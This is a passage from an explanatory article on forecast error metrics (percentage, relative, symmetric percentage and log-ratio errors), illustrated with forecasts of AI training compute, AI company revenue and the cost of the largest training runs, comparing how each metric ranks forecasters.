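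### Ranking forecasters who do not shade

Percentage error also distorts rankings when nobody tries to exploit it. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist who always forecast 0.05 beat the statistician on this metric. The table gives the scores, and its last row shows how the statistician scores when she adjusts her forecast to each metric. In the APE and relative error columns, 1.00 means 100%.

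| Forecaster | Absolute error | APE | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, adjusting to each metric | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The APEs are enormous because the simulated price sometimes comes very close to zero, and dividing an ordinary error by such a price gives a percentage in the millions. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and so is the optimist's APE, to within rounding. In this simulation APE therefore measures little more than the size of the forecast. The statistician does best under APE by forecasting the smallest positive number she can. Gneiting used 10^-10, which gave an APE of 100%.

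A simulation with prices near zero is an extreme case, but *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* found the same pattern in real stock-price forecasts. Among several methods of combining the forecasts into one number, those that always gave a number below the mean or median generally scored better on percentage error, and those that always gave a higher one ranked better on relative error. Tofallis reports more generally that analysts who use MAPE to choose between prediction methods systematically end up with methods that predict too low.

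### Outcomes at or near zero

APE is undefined when the outcome is zero, because it divides by the outcome. Kolassa warns that some forecasting software leaves such cases out. Forecasts of 100 and 1,000 then count as equally good, although acting on them could have very different consequences. An AI question could easily resolve at zero, for instance one about how many models will exceed some compute threshold by a given date.

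Small outcomes above zero also cause problems. Across the seven quantities in the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts have a MAPE of 46%. About two-thirds of that comes from the question about public concern, where the forecast was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%. If the outcome were 1%, the single monthly reading that Cotra cites, the MAPE would fall to 29%. Under relative error, the average is 32%, and revenue contributes the most.

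One fix is the weighted MAPE, which divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the outcomes. *Error measures* explains that this equals an average of the APEs weighted by outcome. It is defined as long as at least one outcome is above zero, and in a large pool the forecast that minimizes it is close to the median. But it brings back the problem of scale. For the two training runs it gives 9.8%, almost exactly the percentage error on the large run alone, and it cannot combine dollars with FLOP.

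### Where MAPE does little harm

MAPE is useful because a manager can understand "we were 4% out" without knowing the unit or the size of the business, and because errors in forecasts of very different things can be averaged together. *Error measures* describes MAPE's downward bias as an issue that "does not necessarily invalidate its use".

The bias hardly matters when errors are small. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) reports MAPEs of about 2.5% to 4.4% for models that predicted electricity demand from historical information alone. If a forecast is 4% too low, dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome raises the error from 4% to 4.2%. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found, in a large empirical study, only small discrepancies between the rankings that different metrics gave to forecasting methods.

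In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared TimesFM-3, a general-purpose forecasting model that Google released in August 2026, with five classical methods. They generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes, at four lengths per process, so that no model could have seen the data in training. Each method forecast the next twelve values of each series.

They report that MAPE ranks the methods differently from the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the forecast's error by a naive method's typical past error. In their example, a seasonal process, the "seasonal naive" rule, which repeats the value from one season earlier, had the lowest MAPE at 2.36%, followed by TimesFM-3 at 2.80%. On MASE, a classical method called AutoARIMA came first for all but the shortest series.

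But this example compares MAPE averaged over all four lengths with MASE rankings for one length at a time. Averaging MASE over the same four lengths gives 1.03 for seasonal naive, 1.23 for TimesFM-3 and 1.27 for AutoARIMA, and all six methods then come out in the same order on both metrics. The order also matches for five of the other seven processes on which MAPE has a value. One exception is a trending process on which TimesFM-3 is first on MAPE, at 9.21% against 9.39% for a combination of classical methods, but the combination is narrowly first on MASE. In the other exception, the methods in third and fourth place swap.

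So the simulation is better evidence that MAPE is harmless than that it is harmful, at least for series like these, where most values are around 100 and most average errors are between 1.5% and 10%. The exception is the ninth process, which imitates a product that customers buy only occasionally. About 70% of its values are zero, and every one of its series contains a zero, so MAPE is undefined for all of them. Ebrahim and colleagues note that the other error measures disagree most on this process, so a comparison based on MAPE would leave out the hardest case.

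Percentages also need a scale with a meaningful zero. Kolassa gives the example of temperature, where 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. RE-Bench has a similar weakness because its zero is the score of the starting code its designers supplied. The survey's forecast of 1.1 against an outcome of 1.13 has an APE of 2.7%, but starting code with a different score would have given a different percentage for the same miss.

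### Fast-growing AI quantities

Many AI quantities don't meet the small-error condition. When a quantity grows several-fold over the forecast period, a forecast of no growth has an APE below 100%, while any forecast above double the outcome has an APE above 100%. Combined AI revenue in the survey rose from $4.7 billion to $30.4 billion. A respondent who predicted no change would have had an APE of 85%. One who predicted $60 billion would have had an APE of 97%, although $60 billion is about twice the outcome and $4.7 billion is less than a sixth of it.

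Over longer periods the comparison becomes absurd. Suppose training compute grows by exactly 5× a year for six years, which multiplies it by 15,625.

| Growth the forecaster expects | Forecast, as a multiple of the starting value | APE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.99% |
| 4× a year | 4,096 | 74% |
| 5.7× a year | 34,296 | 119% |
| 6× a year | 46,656 | 199% |

A forecaster who expected growth of 5.7× a year would be inside Epoch AI's interval for the historical rate, 4× to 6×, but would score worse than one who expected no progress. Forecasts at the two ends of the interval have MAPEs of 74% and 199%. An accurate forecast still scores best, but among inaccurate ones, MAPE penalises underestimates of growth less than overestimates.

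If an organiser announces that MAPE will decide the ranking, entrants who understand the metric will lower their forecasts, especially on the questions where they are least certain. If the organiser doesn't announce it, entrants who were already cautious about growth will tend to rank near the top. In either case, someone who plans electricity supply or regulation around the winning forecasts is likely to prepare for too little growth. Rostami-Tabar makes the same complaint about businesses, where a low MAPE may earn the forecaster a better bonus but leave the company with forecasts too conservative to be useful.

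Ranking forecasts by relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast, would instead favour guessing too high. In the compute example, a forecast of 100× growth a year would overshoot the outcome by a factor of 64 million, yet its relative error would be just under 100%. A forecast of 3× a year would have a relative error of about 2,000%. The usual compromise, the symmetric percentage error, divides the miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

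## Symmetric percentage error

The symmetric absolute percentage error (sAPE) of a forecast is

sAPE = |forecast − outcome| / ((forecast + outcome) / 2)

The average sAPE over a set of forecasts is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). The AI Digest survey's revenue forecast missed by $14.4 billion, and the average of forecast and outcome is $23.2 billion, so the sAPE is 62%. The public concern forecast missed by 1.375 points, and the average is about 1.31, so the sAPE is 105%. Both scores lie between the APE and the relative error, because the divisor lies between the outcome and the forecast.

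sAPE removes the advantage that APE gives to very low guesses. In the earlier revenue example, the respondent who predicted no change beat the one who predicted $60 billion under APE. Under sAPE they score 146% and 66%, so the second respondent wins. sAPE is also less sensitive to a small outcome. If the outcome for public concern is 1% instead of 0.625%, the MAPE over the survey's seven quantities falls from 46% to 29%, while the sMAPE falls only from 32% to 27%.

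### Published versions differ

With the formula above, the sAPE of a quantity that cannot be negative ranges from 0% to 200%. Some people divide by the sum of forecast and outcome instead of their average, which halves every score and gives a range of 0% to 100%. The two survey forecasts would then score 31% and 52%. Hyndman traces the first version to Armstrong, who called it the "adjusted MAPE" in 1985, and the halved version to a 1986 paper by Flores. The *SMAPE* documentation page for permetrics, a Python library of error metrics, lists four variants.

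Halving the score doesn't affect rankings, but it makes published scores easy to misread. On the 200% scale, an sAPE of s (written as a decimal) means the forecast was off by a factor of (2 + s) / (2 − s), so a score of 40% means a factor of 1.5. On the 100% scale, 40% means a factor of about 2.3.

The versions also treat negative numbers differently. Armstrong's formula can give a negative error, or require a division by zero, if the forecast and the outcome have opposite signs. Most later versions avoid this by using the absolute values of both numbers in the divisor, but then the error is always 200% when the signs differ. If an analyst predicts that an AI company will make a profit of $1 billion and it loses money instead, the sAPE is 200% whether the loss is $1 billion or $50 billion.

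### Two meanings of "symmetric"

Swapping the forecast and the outcome leaves sAPE unchanged. A forecast of 50 for an outcome of 100 scores 67%, and so does a forecast of 100 for an outcome of 50. The score depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. If x is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of that ratio, the larger number is exp(x) times the smaller one, so

sAPE = 2 × (exp(x) − 1) / (exp(x) + 1) = 2 × tanh(x / 2)

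Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1. Since x is the same for a forecast that is double the outcome and one that is half the outcome, both score 67%. For small misses, sAPE is almost equal to x. Bosse and colleagues found that the two stay close even when forecast and outcome differ by a factor of two or three. At a factor of two, x is 0.69 and sAPE is 0.67.

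"Symmetric" can also mean that forecasts that miss by the same amount in the original units get the same score. Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, objected that the metric lacks this property, especially for large errors. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 both miss by 50 but score 67% and 40%. The gap is minor for small misses, with forecasts of 90 and 110 scoring 10.5% and 9.5%.

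People often confuse the two meanings of "symmetric." *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) states that sMAPE treats overestimates and underestimates "of the same magnitude" identically, which is true only if magnitude means a ratio. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) describe both properties and warn that evaluators who use sMAPE may select a model that forecasts slightly too high.

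Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, call sMAPE "significantly biased toward the large forecasts". Forecasts of three times the outcome and one third of the outcome both score 100%. The first misses by twice the outcome and the second by only two-thirds of it, so they consider the equal score unfair. Their complaint is reasonable if each extra dollar or hospital bed of error matters equally. But if the quantity grows multiplicatively, as compute and revenue do, both forecasts are off by the same factor, and there is a good case for giving them the same score.

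Tabataba and her colleagues also deny that MAPE favours low forecasts, but they consider only outcomes that are already known.

### Very large misses score almost alike

Because tanh levels off, sAPE hardly distinguishes between bad forecasts and terrible ones.

| Forecast too high or too low by a factor of | sAPE |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 10 | 164% |
| 100 | 196% |
| 1,000 | 199.6% |

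sMAPE rises by 67 points when a forecast goes from perfect to off by a factor of two, but by less than four points when the error grows from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000. This can distort an average. Suppose one forecaster is off by a factor of three on both of two questions, and another is exactly right on one and off by a factor of 1,000 on the other. Their sMAPEs are 100% and 99.8%, so the second forecaster ranks ahead.

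This flattening doesn't matter for quantities that vary by a few per cent, but it does for training compute over several years. In the earlier example, compute grows by 5× a year for six years.

| Growth the forecaster expects | Forecast too low or too high by a factor of | sAPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,625 | 199.97% |
| 2× a year | 244 | 198% |
| 3× a year | 21 | 182% |
| 4× a year | 3.8 | 117% |
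| 6× a year | 3.0 | 100% |

These scores are in a sensible order, unlike the APEs for the same example. But a forecaster who expected compute to double every year scored less than two points better than one who expected no growth, despite understanding the trend far better.

Real flu forecasts show a similar compression. Tabataba and her colleagues scored six methods on how well they forecast the size of the 2013–14 season's peak in one US region. The worst method's mean absolute error was 4,992 cases, 67% higher than the best method's 2,990. The sMAPEs of the same two methods were 1.04 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference of only 16%. A third method had the lowest sMAPE, by a margin of 0.003.

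*Time Series Forecasting via Learning Convolutionally Low-Rank Models* (2021) gives a smaller example, in which a model predicts 10 and 1 when the outcomes are 1 and 1. The sMAPE is 82%, and the RMSE divided by the average outcome is 636%.

Some evaluators want an error metric to have an upper limit. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, count it as an advantage that a single very inaccurate forecast can't dominate the average. The *sMAPE* documentation for NeuroBench, a benchmark of brain-inspired computing, explains that the models it tests on chaotic systems sometimes produce predictions that diverge to infinity. Each of these counts as 200%, so the average over many runs stays finite. A limit makes sense when a huge miss is a numerical accident, but in a forecast of AI progress, a miss by a factor of 100 usually comes from what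 the forecaster believed, and the score should reflect its size.

### The best forecast under sAPE

If a forecaster's probability distribution is symmetric and single-peaked on a logarithmic scale, as a lognormal is, the true value is more likely to fall within any given factor of her median than within the same factor of any other number. sAPE depends only on the factor by which a forecast misses, and rises with it, so reporting the median minimizes her expected sAPE. The hypothetical forecaster of the largest training run should therefore report her median, M.

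| Her forecast | Expected sAPE |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | 200% |
| 0.14M (best under APE) | 134% |
| M (median) | 89% |
| 2.66M (mean) | 103% |
| 7.1M (best under relative error) | 134% |

Neither direction of error pays, however wide her interval is. This is the strongest argument for sAPE over the two percentage errors it replaces.

The result depends on the shape of the forecaster's probability distribution. Suppose another forecaster sees a 40% chance that the largest training run will stay at its present size, and a 20% chance each that it will grow 10-fold, 100-fold or 1,000-fold. Her median forecast, 10-fold growth, has an expected sAPE of 137%. She minimizes her expected sAPE, at 112%, by forecasting no growth, although she believes there is a 60% chance that the run will be at least ten times larger.

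This happens because all distant misses receive nearly the same penalty. A forecast between several possible outcomes is closer to the far ones but barely reduces their penalty, so the forecaster does better to choose the most likely cluster of outcomes and predict it accurately. Beliefs about AI can easily form separate clusters, for example if she thinks that a shortage of chips or electricity will either halt growth or hardly matter.

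When beliefs are less spread out, the pull is small. In the dice example, the best constant forecast under sAPE is 4, compared with 2 under APE and 5 under relative error. Its expected score is 46%, and a forecast of 3 is nearly as good at 48%.

### Zeros and small values

One reason to prefer sMAPE to MAPE is that it can still be computed when the outcome is zero, as long as the forecast is above zero. But the score is then 200% whatever the forecast was, which Kolassa (2026) lists among the metric's faults in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*. He also notes that if the outcomes are counts, the best forecast under sMAPE is always a whole number, and that it is zero if zeros are common enough.

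This last problem could arise with an AI question. Suppose a forecaster is estimating how many companies will have trained a model above some compute threshold by a certain date. She thinks there is a 40% chance of none, and a 20% chance each of 1, 5 or 25. Her median is 1. Her expected sAPE is 144% if she answers 1, 133% if she answers 5, and 120% if she answers 0. The best answer under sAPE is that no company will have done it, even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that at least one will. Kolassa concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it.

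Symmetric percentage error is unstable for values near zero, where a tiny absolute miss can count as 150%. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes a modified version, introduced by Suilin in 2017, that stops the divisor from falling below a fixed floor. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses this version because both of its datasets contain values close to zero. Slawek Smyl published another variant, for series with many zeros, in the journal *Foresight* in 2025.

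Hewamalage and her colleagues object that any fixed floor is arbitrary, because the right level depends on the size of the numbers. Suilin's version adds 0.1 to the sum of forecast and outcome, and uses 0.6 if the result is lower. If an evaluator enters the public concern forecast as 2 and 0.625 per cent, the modified score is 101%. If she enters the same numbers as the fractions 0.02 and 0.00625, the floor applies and the score is 4.6%. The score again depends on the choice of unit, the problem percentage errors were meant to solve.

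Hyndman sees little point in using sMAPE except to compare a new method with the published results of the M3 forecasting competition, which used it, though he could not reproduce those results with any of the definitions. He prefers MAPE where it makes sense, or the mean absolute scaled error. MAPE doesn't make sense for quantities that may grow 100-fold. For those, a simpler option is to drop the tanh from sAPE and score the logarithm of the ratio directly.

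## Log-ratio error

The log-ratio error of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome:

ln(forecast / outcome) = ln(forecast) − ln(outcome)

The log-ratio error is negative for a forecast that is too low and positive for one that is too high. An evaluator can score a forecast by the error's absolute value or its square. For the AI Digest survey's revenue forecast ($16 billion against $30.4 billion), the absolute value is 0.64 and the square is 0.41. For its public concern forecast (2% against 0.625%), they are 1.16 and 1.35. Because the units cancel in the ratio, an evaluator can average the scores for the two forecasts.

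Like the symmetric percentage error, this score depends only on the factor by which a forecast missed. It is close to the percentage errors for small misses, because ln(1 + e) is close to e when the relative error e is small, but it diverges from them for large misses.

| Forecast | APE | Relative error | sAPE | Absolute log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too high | 10% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 0.095 |
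| 10% too low | 10% | 11.1% | 10.5% | 0.105 |
| Double the outcome | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0.69 |
| Half the outcome | 50% | 100% | 67% | 0.69 |
| Ten times the outcome | 900% | 90% | 164% | 2.30 |
| One tenth of the outcome | 90% | 900% | 164% | 2.30 |

The log-ratio error has no upper limit, and each further factor of ten adds 2.30. sMAPE oddly ranked a forecaster who was off by a factor of three on both of two questions behind one who was exactly right on one question and off by a factor of 1,000 on the other. Their mean log-ratio errors are 1.10 and 3.45, so this metric ranks the first forecaster well ahead.

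Some evaluators use base-10 logarithms, which give the error in orders of magnitude. The revenue forecast was off by 0.28 orders of magnitude and the public concern forecast by 0.51. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same factor, so rankings don't change.

### Reporting the error as a factor

Exponentiating a log-ratio error converts it to a factor. The revenue forecast was off by exp(0.64), or 1.9 times, and the public concern forecast by exp(1.16), or 3.2 times. For a set of forecasts, the evaluator averages the absolute log errors before exponentiating. The average for these two is 0.90, so the typical miss is a factor of 2.5. With the squared form, the evaluator takes the square root of the average before exponentiating, which gives 2.6.

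Averaging the logarithms before converting back to a factor gives a different result from converting first and then averaging. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute for some models from their benchmark scores, and it tested the method on models whose compute is known. In the seven comparisons it lists, the estimates were off by factors of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.1, 3.2 and 4.6. Epoch AI gives the average error as a factor of 2.2, which matches the ordinary mean of the seven. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 2.0, because large factors raise an ordinary mean more than they raise a geometric mean.

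Morley, Brito and Welling, who forecast radiation in space, prefer the median to either average. In *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (2018), they take the median absolute log error, exponentiate it and subtract one to get a percentage they call the median symmetric accuracy. For Epoch AI's seven estimates it is 90%, so half of them were off by a factor of 1.9 or less. A companion measure keeps the signs of the errors, and its value of +21% for the same estimates means they tended to be too high.

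They wanted to keep the readability of MAPE without its bias. Tofallis had the same complaint about MAPE and proposed replacing it with the log of the "accuracy ratio", the forecast divided by the outcome. He simulated data whose scatter grows in proportion to its size, and found the log ratio far better than MAPE at choosing between prediction methods. He also proved that a model fitted by minimizing the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean. This makes it easier to interpret than a model fitted by minimizing MAPE, which predicts no familiar statistic.

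### The median and the geometric mean

Under the absolute form, the best forecast is the median of the forecaster's beliefs, whatever their shape, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the possible outcomes. Under the squared form, the earlier result for squared error applies to the logarithm, so the best ln(forecast) is the mean of ln(outcome), and the best forecast is the exponential of that mean, which is the geometric mean.

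For a lognormal belief the two coincide, so the hypothetical forecaster of the largest training run should report her median M under both forms.

| Her forecast | Expected absolute log error | Expected squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | no limit | no limit |
| 0.14M (best under APE) | 2.06 | 5.80 |
| M (median) | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| 2.66M (mean) | 1.38 | 2.92 |
| 7.1M (best under relative error) | 2.06 | 5.80 |

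Even with the best forecast, the forecaster should expect to miss by a factor of about three, since exp(1.12) is 3.1. Log-ratio error gives the worst score to a forecast near zero, which wins under percentage error.

The two forms give different results when a forecaster's beliefs are skewed on a logarithmic scale. For example, a forecaster might put 60% on a value of 1 and 40% on 100, perhaps because a new product will either stay small or take off.

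| Forecast | Expected absolute log error | Expected squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 1.84 | 8.48 |
| 6.3 (geometric mean) | 2.21 | 5.09 |
| 40.6 (arithmetic mean) | 2.58 | 8.56 |

The absolute form is minimized by a forecast of 1, which ignores a 40% chance of an outcome a hundred times larger. This forecast is also unstable, because if the probability of the large outcome rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from 1 to 100, while the geometric mean only moves from 9.5 to 10.5. The squared form gives a more stable forecast, but here that forecast is 6.3, a value the forecaster is certain won't occur. A planner who needs to know about both scenarios should ask for their probabilities.

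Neither absolute nor squared log error pulls the forecast into the largest cluster of probability, as sAPE tends to. The forecaster who saw a 40% chance of no growth in the largest training run, and 20% each for growth of 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold, did best under sAPE by forecasting no growth. Her best forecast is 10-fold growth under absolute log error and about 16-fold under squared log error.

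### Growth rates

Log-ratio error suits quantities that grow by multiplication because it measures the error in the growth rate. Suppose a quantity starts at y₀ and grows at an average continuous rate r for t years, and a forecaster who starts from the same value expects a rate of q. The starting value cancels:

ln(forecast / outcome) = ln(y₀ × exp(qt)) − ln(y₀ × exp(rt)) = t × (q − r)

Bosse and colleagues derive this for epidemics. In the earlier training-compute example, two forecasters misjudged the growth rate by 0.2 in opposite directions. After three years, the high forecast had 1.8 times the absolute error of the low one, but both had a log error of 0.6. After six years, both log errors would be 1.2.

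The formula assumes that the forecaster knew the starting value. If she didn't, the log error is the sum of two parts, one for the starting value and one for the growth. The survey's revenue question shows how useful this is. Respondents saw a starting value of $4.7 billion, when the true one was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times in the year, and the actual growth was 4.75 times. So the log error splits into

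- ln(4.7 / 6.4) = −0.31 from the outdated starting value
- ln(3.4 / 4.75) = −0.33 from the growth forecast

Nearly half of the error came from the information in the question, at least for respondents who multiplied the starting value they were given. The error in dollars can't be split this cleanly because the two sources of error compound.

### Backtests of technology forecasts

Researchers who study technology costs have long used a logarithmic scale because these costs tend to fall by a steady percentage. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies. They tested six proposed laws of progress by "hindcasting", which means fitting each law to the data up to a past year and predicting the years that followed. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the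 predicted and actual costs, so they could compare products with very different prices.

Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The square root of the log error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, so the log error grew faster than linearly.

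In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), which covers 66 technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each log error by the technology's past volatility, the typical size of its year-to-year departures from trend. They did this because a forecast that is off by a factor of two is more surprising for a technology whose cost changes smoothly than for one whose cost fluctuates widely. After this adjustment and another for the forecast horizon, errors from very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

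Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk around a steady trend. In its simplest version, the expected squared log error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the volatility and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ² term comes from having misjudged the trend, an error that grows with every year of extrapolation. With five years of past data, the typical log error is 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five and 5.5K after ten.

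This also shows a weakness in converting log errors into errors in the annual growth rate. Dividing the log error by the horizon gives 1.1K after one year but only 0.63K after five, because some of the shocks cancel out. Comparing one-year and five-year forecasts on this basis makes the longer ones look more accurate than they should.

Adjusting for volatility is attractive for AI because an error of a factor of two means something very different for next year's compute than for next year's share of electricity demand. But the adjustment needs a reasonably long record. Annualized revenue data for the leading AI companies go back only a few years, and a volatility estimated from three or four yearly changes would be unreliable.

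### Forecasts of the most expensive training run

In 2020 Cotra published a report on when the compute needed for transformative AI might become affordable. As one input, she estimated that the most expensive training run by 2025 would use $1 billion of compute. Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts forecast how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar reports a median of $35 million for the superforecasters in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* and $60 million for the experts in a companion post.

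The participants' written reasons help explain the low figures. One team wrote that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or expected a shortage of text to keep models small.

Cotra's forecast was almost 30 times the superforecasters'. The largest known run for 2025 is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million. For 2024, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its highest estimate for a released model. The table scores the three forecasts against these outcomes.

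| Metric | Cotra ($1B forecast, $490M outcome) | Superforecasters ($35M, $192M) | Experts ($60M, $192M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | $510M | $157M | $132M |
| APE | 104% | 82% | 69% |
| Relative error | 51% | 449% | 220% |
| sAPE | 68% | 138% | 105% |
| Absolute log-ratio error | 0.71 | 1.70 | 1.16 |
| The same, as a factor | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Cotra comes last on absolute error and APE, and first on the other metrics. When Hadshar compared the forecasts, it was too early to tell whether Cotra's or the superforecasters' would prove more accurate. With these outcomes, the answer depends on the metric. The log-ratio ranking is the most sensible here, because the disagreement was about how fast spending would multiply. Cotra's forecast was twice the outcome, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth of it.

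The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. Cotra's forecast was for a year later, and she made it two years earlier. Her figure was also in 2020 dollars, and US prices rose by about a quarter over the period, so her overestimate was nearer a factor of 2.5. In 2022 she lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025. Her more conservative figure of $300 million, adjusted for the same price rise, would have been too low by a factor of 1.3.

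The growth formula converts the superforecasters' error into annual growth rates. The tournament closed 26 months before the end of 2024. Starting from the $10 million that one team cited, spending would have had to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year to reach the forecast of $35 million, but it grew by a factor of 3.9 a year to reach $192 million.

### Zeros and very small values

Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the log error is infinite when either the forecast or the outcome is zero and the other is positive. One such case makes the average error infinite. Negative quantities, such as a company's losses, have no real logarithm.

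The usual remedy is to add a small constant *a*, often 1, to both numbers and score ln(forecast + a) against ln(outcome + a). The earlier forecaster saw a 40% chance that no company would pass a compute threshold and a 20% chance each of 1, 5 or 25 companies. Her best answer under sAPE was zero. With 1 added, her best answer is 1 company under the absolute form and about 2 under the squared form, and both summarize her beliefs better than zero does.

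The constant added before taking logarithms affects the score most for values close to it. As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues suggest that it makes little difference to values more than 5 times its size and a negligible difference to values more than 50 times its size. They tried several constants on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries. With a constant of 0.001, the smallest countries counted most in the average. With a constant ten times the median count, the large countries dominated, almost as they would without logarithms.

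Adding 1 to the forecast and the outcome before taking logs makes the error depend on the unit again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes an XPT question on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the outcome was 0.01 million. Adding 1 to the figures in millions of tonnes gives a log error of 0.27, a miss by a factor of 1.3. Adding 1 to the same figures in tonnes gives a log error of 3.47, a factor of 32.

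Adding a constant works well for counts, where 1 is a natural unit. For money or compute, any constant is arbitrary, and usually unnecessary because the quantity can't plausibly be zero. Where zero is plausible, an organiser can ask forecasters for the probability of zero and, separately, for the size of the quantity if it isn't zero.

### Totals

Adding up forecasts that are best under log-ratio error usually underestimates the total. Suppose a company funds ten independent projects, each with a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth 100. The medians sum to 10 and the geometric means to 63, but the expected total is 406. There is only a 0.6% chance that the total falls below 63, because that requires all ten projects to be worth 1. The laboratory that budgeted for ten training runs by adding medians had the same problem.

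A buyer who needs a total can ask for a forecast of the total. The AI Digest did this when it asked for the combined revenue of three companies, and log-ratio error is a reasonable way to score the answers. If only separate forecasts exist, the buyer can convert each median into a mean before adding, but this requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. If the separate forecasts will feed directly into a budget, gamma deviance is the better metric, because it rewards reporting the mean.

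### Trivial and huge quantities

Log-ratio error depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome, so a miss on a tiny quantity counts as much as the same proportional miss on a large one. The XPT's carbon-capture forecast was too high by a factor of 32, and its log error was almost seven times that of the superforecasters' forecast for the price of green hydrogen, which was $4.50 per kilogram against an outcome of $7.50. But the carbon-capture miss was only 310,000 tonnes, while the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year.

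Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the scoring. A climate planner who wants to know next year's emissions can ignore the miss. For someone judging how well forecasters understand the spread of new technologies, it is one of the most informative errors in the tournament, because the forecasters expected an industry to grow quickly and it didn't.

Bosse and colleagues tested how much the choice of scale matters by scoring seven models from the European COVID-19 forecasts on both the original counts and their logarithms. They used a score that extends absolute error to forecasts given as ranges. On the original counts, large countries and the peaks of waves dominated the averages. On the log scale, scores were far more even across countries, though slightly higher where counts were low. Model rankings for any single forecast hardly changed, but rankings based on averages over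 many forecasts changed noticeably. A model that tended to overshoot moved up on the log scale, while the hub's combined forecast stayed first on both. Missing a peak was the most heavily penalized mistake on the original scale, while failing to predict an upswing from a low level was penalized more on the log scale.

The log scale evens out the scores only if typical errors grow in proportion to the quantity. Bosse and his colleagues tested this by regressing the score on the size of the forecast. They found exponents between 0.83 and 0.89, whereas exact proportionality would give 1. Errors grew a little more slowly than the counts, which explains the slightly higher log scores in small countries.

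An evaluator can give more weight to questions that matter more. She should fix the weights before the outcomes are known, because a weight that depends on the outcome changes the best forecast, as it does for percentage error. Bosse and colleagues also suggest combining scores from different scales, for instance by adding the error in case counts to the error in their logarithms, weighted by what matters to the user.

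### Outcomes that are themselves estimates

The $192 million outcome for 2024 is an estimate of what Google would have paid to rent the chips at cloud prices. *The AI Index* took this approach from work with Epoch AI. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), it probably overstates the real costs, because developers usually own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. The same paper puts the cost of Gemini Ultra at about $30 million and of GPT-4 at about $40 million when it counts only wear on the chips and electricity. The accounting method therefore changes the estimated cost of Gemini Ultra by a factor of about six, which is more than the superforecasters' error.

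With an outcome of $40 million, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of only 1.1 and the experts were too high by a factor of 1.5, so the order of the two groups reverses. Two forecasts have the same log-ratio error when the outcome equals their geometric mean, which is $46 million for the superforecasters' $35 million and the experts' $60 million. The experts did better only if the true figure was above that. It probably was, because the question also covered unreleased models, and developers were working on larger ones by the end of 2024. The superforecasters would beat Cotra if the true figure was below $71 million, which is harder to rule out.

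The outcome for 2025 depends less on the accounting method. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4 from rental prices and from the depreciation of purchased chips, and got $490 million both ways. But both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which Epoch AI based on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

Training compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimates by precision. For example, it estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4×10^25 FLOP to train, with a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26. Estimates based on benchmark scores were typically off by a factor of 2.0, so a forecaster who knew every model's true compute would appear to miss by a factor of about two if scored against them.

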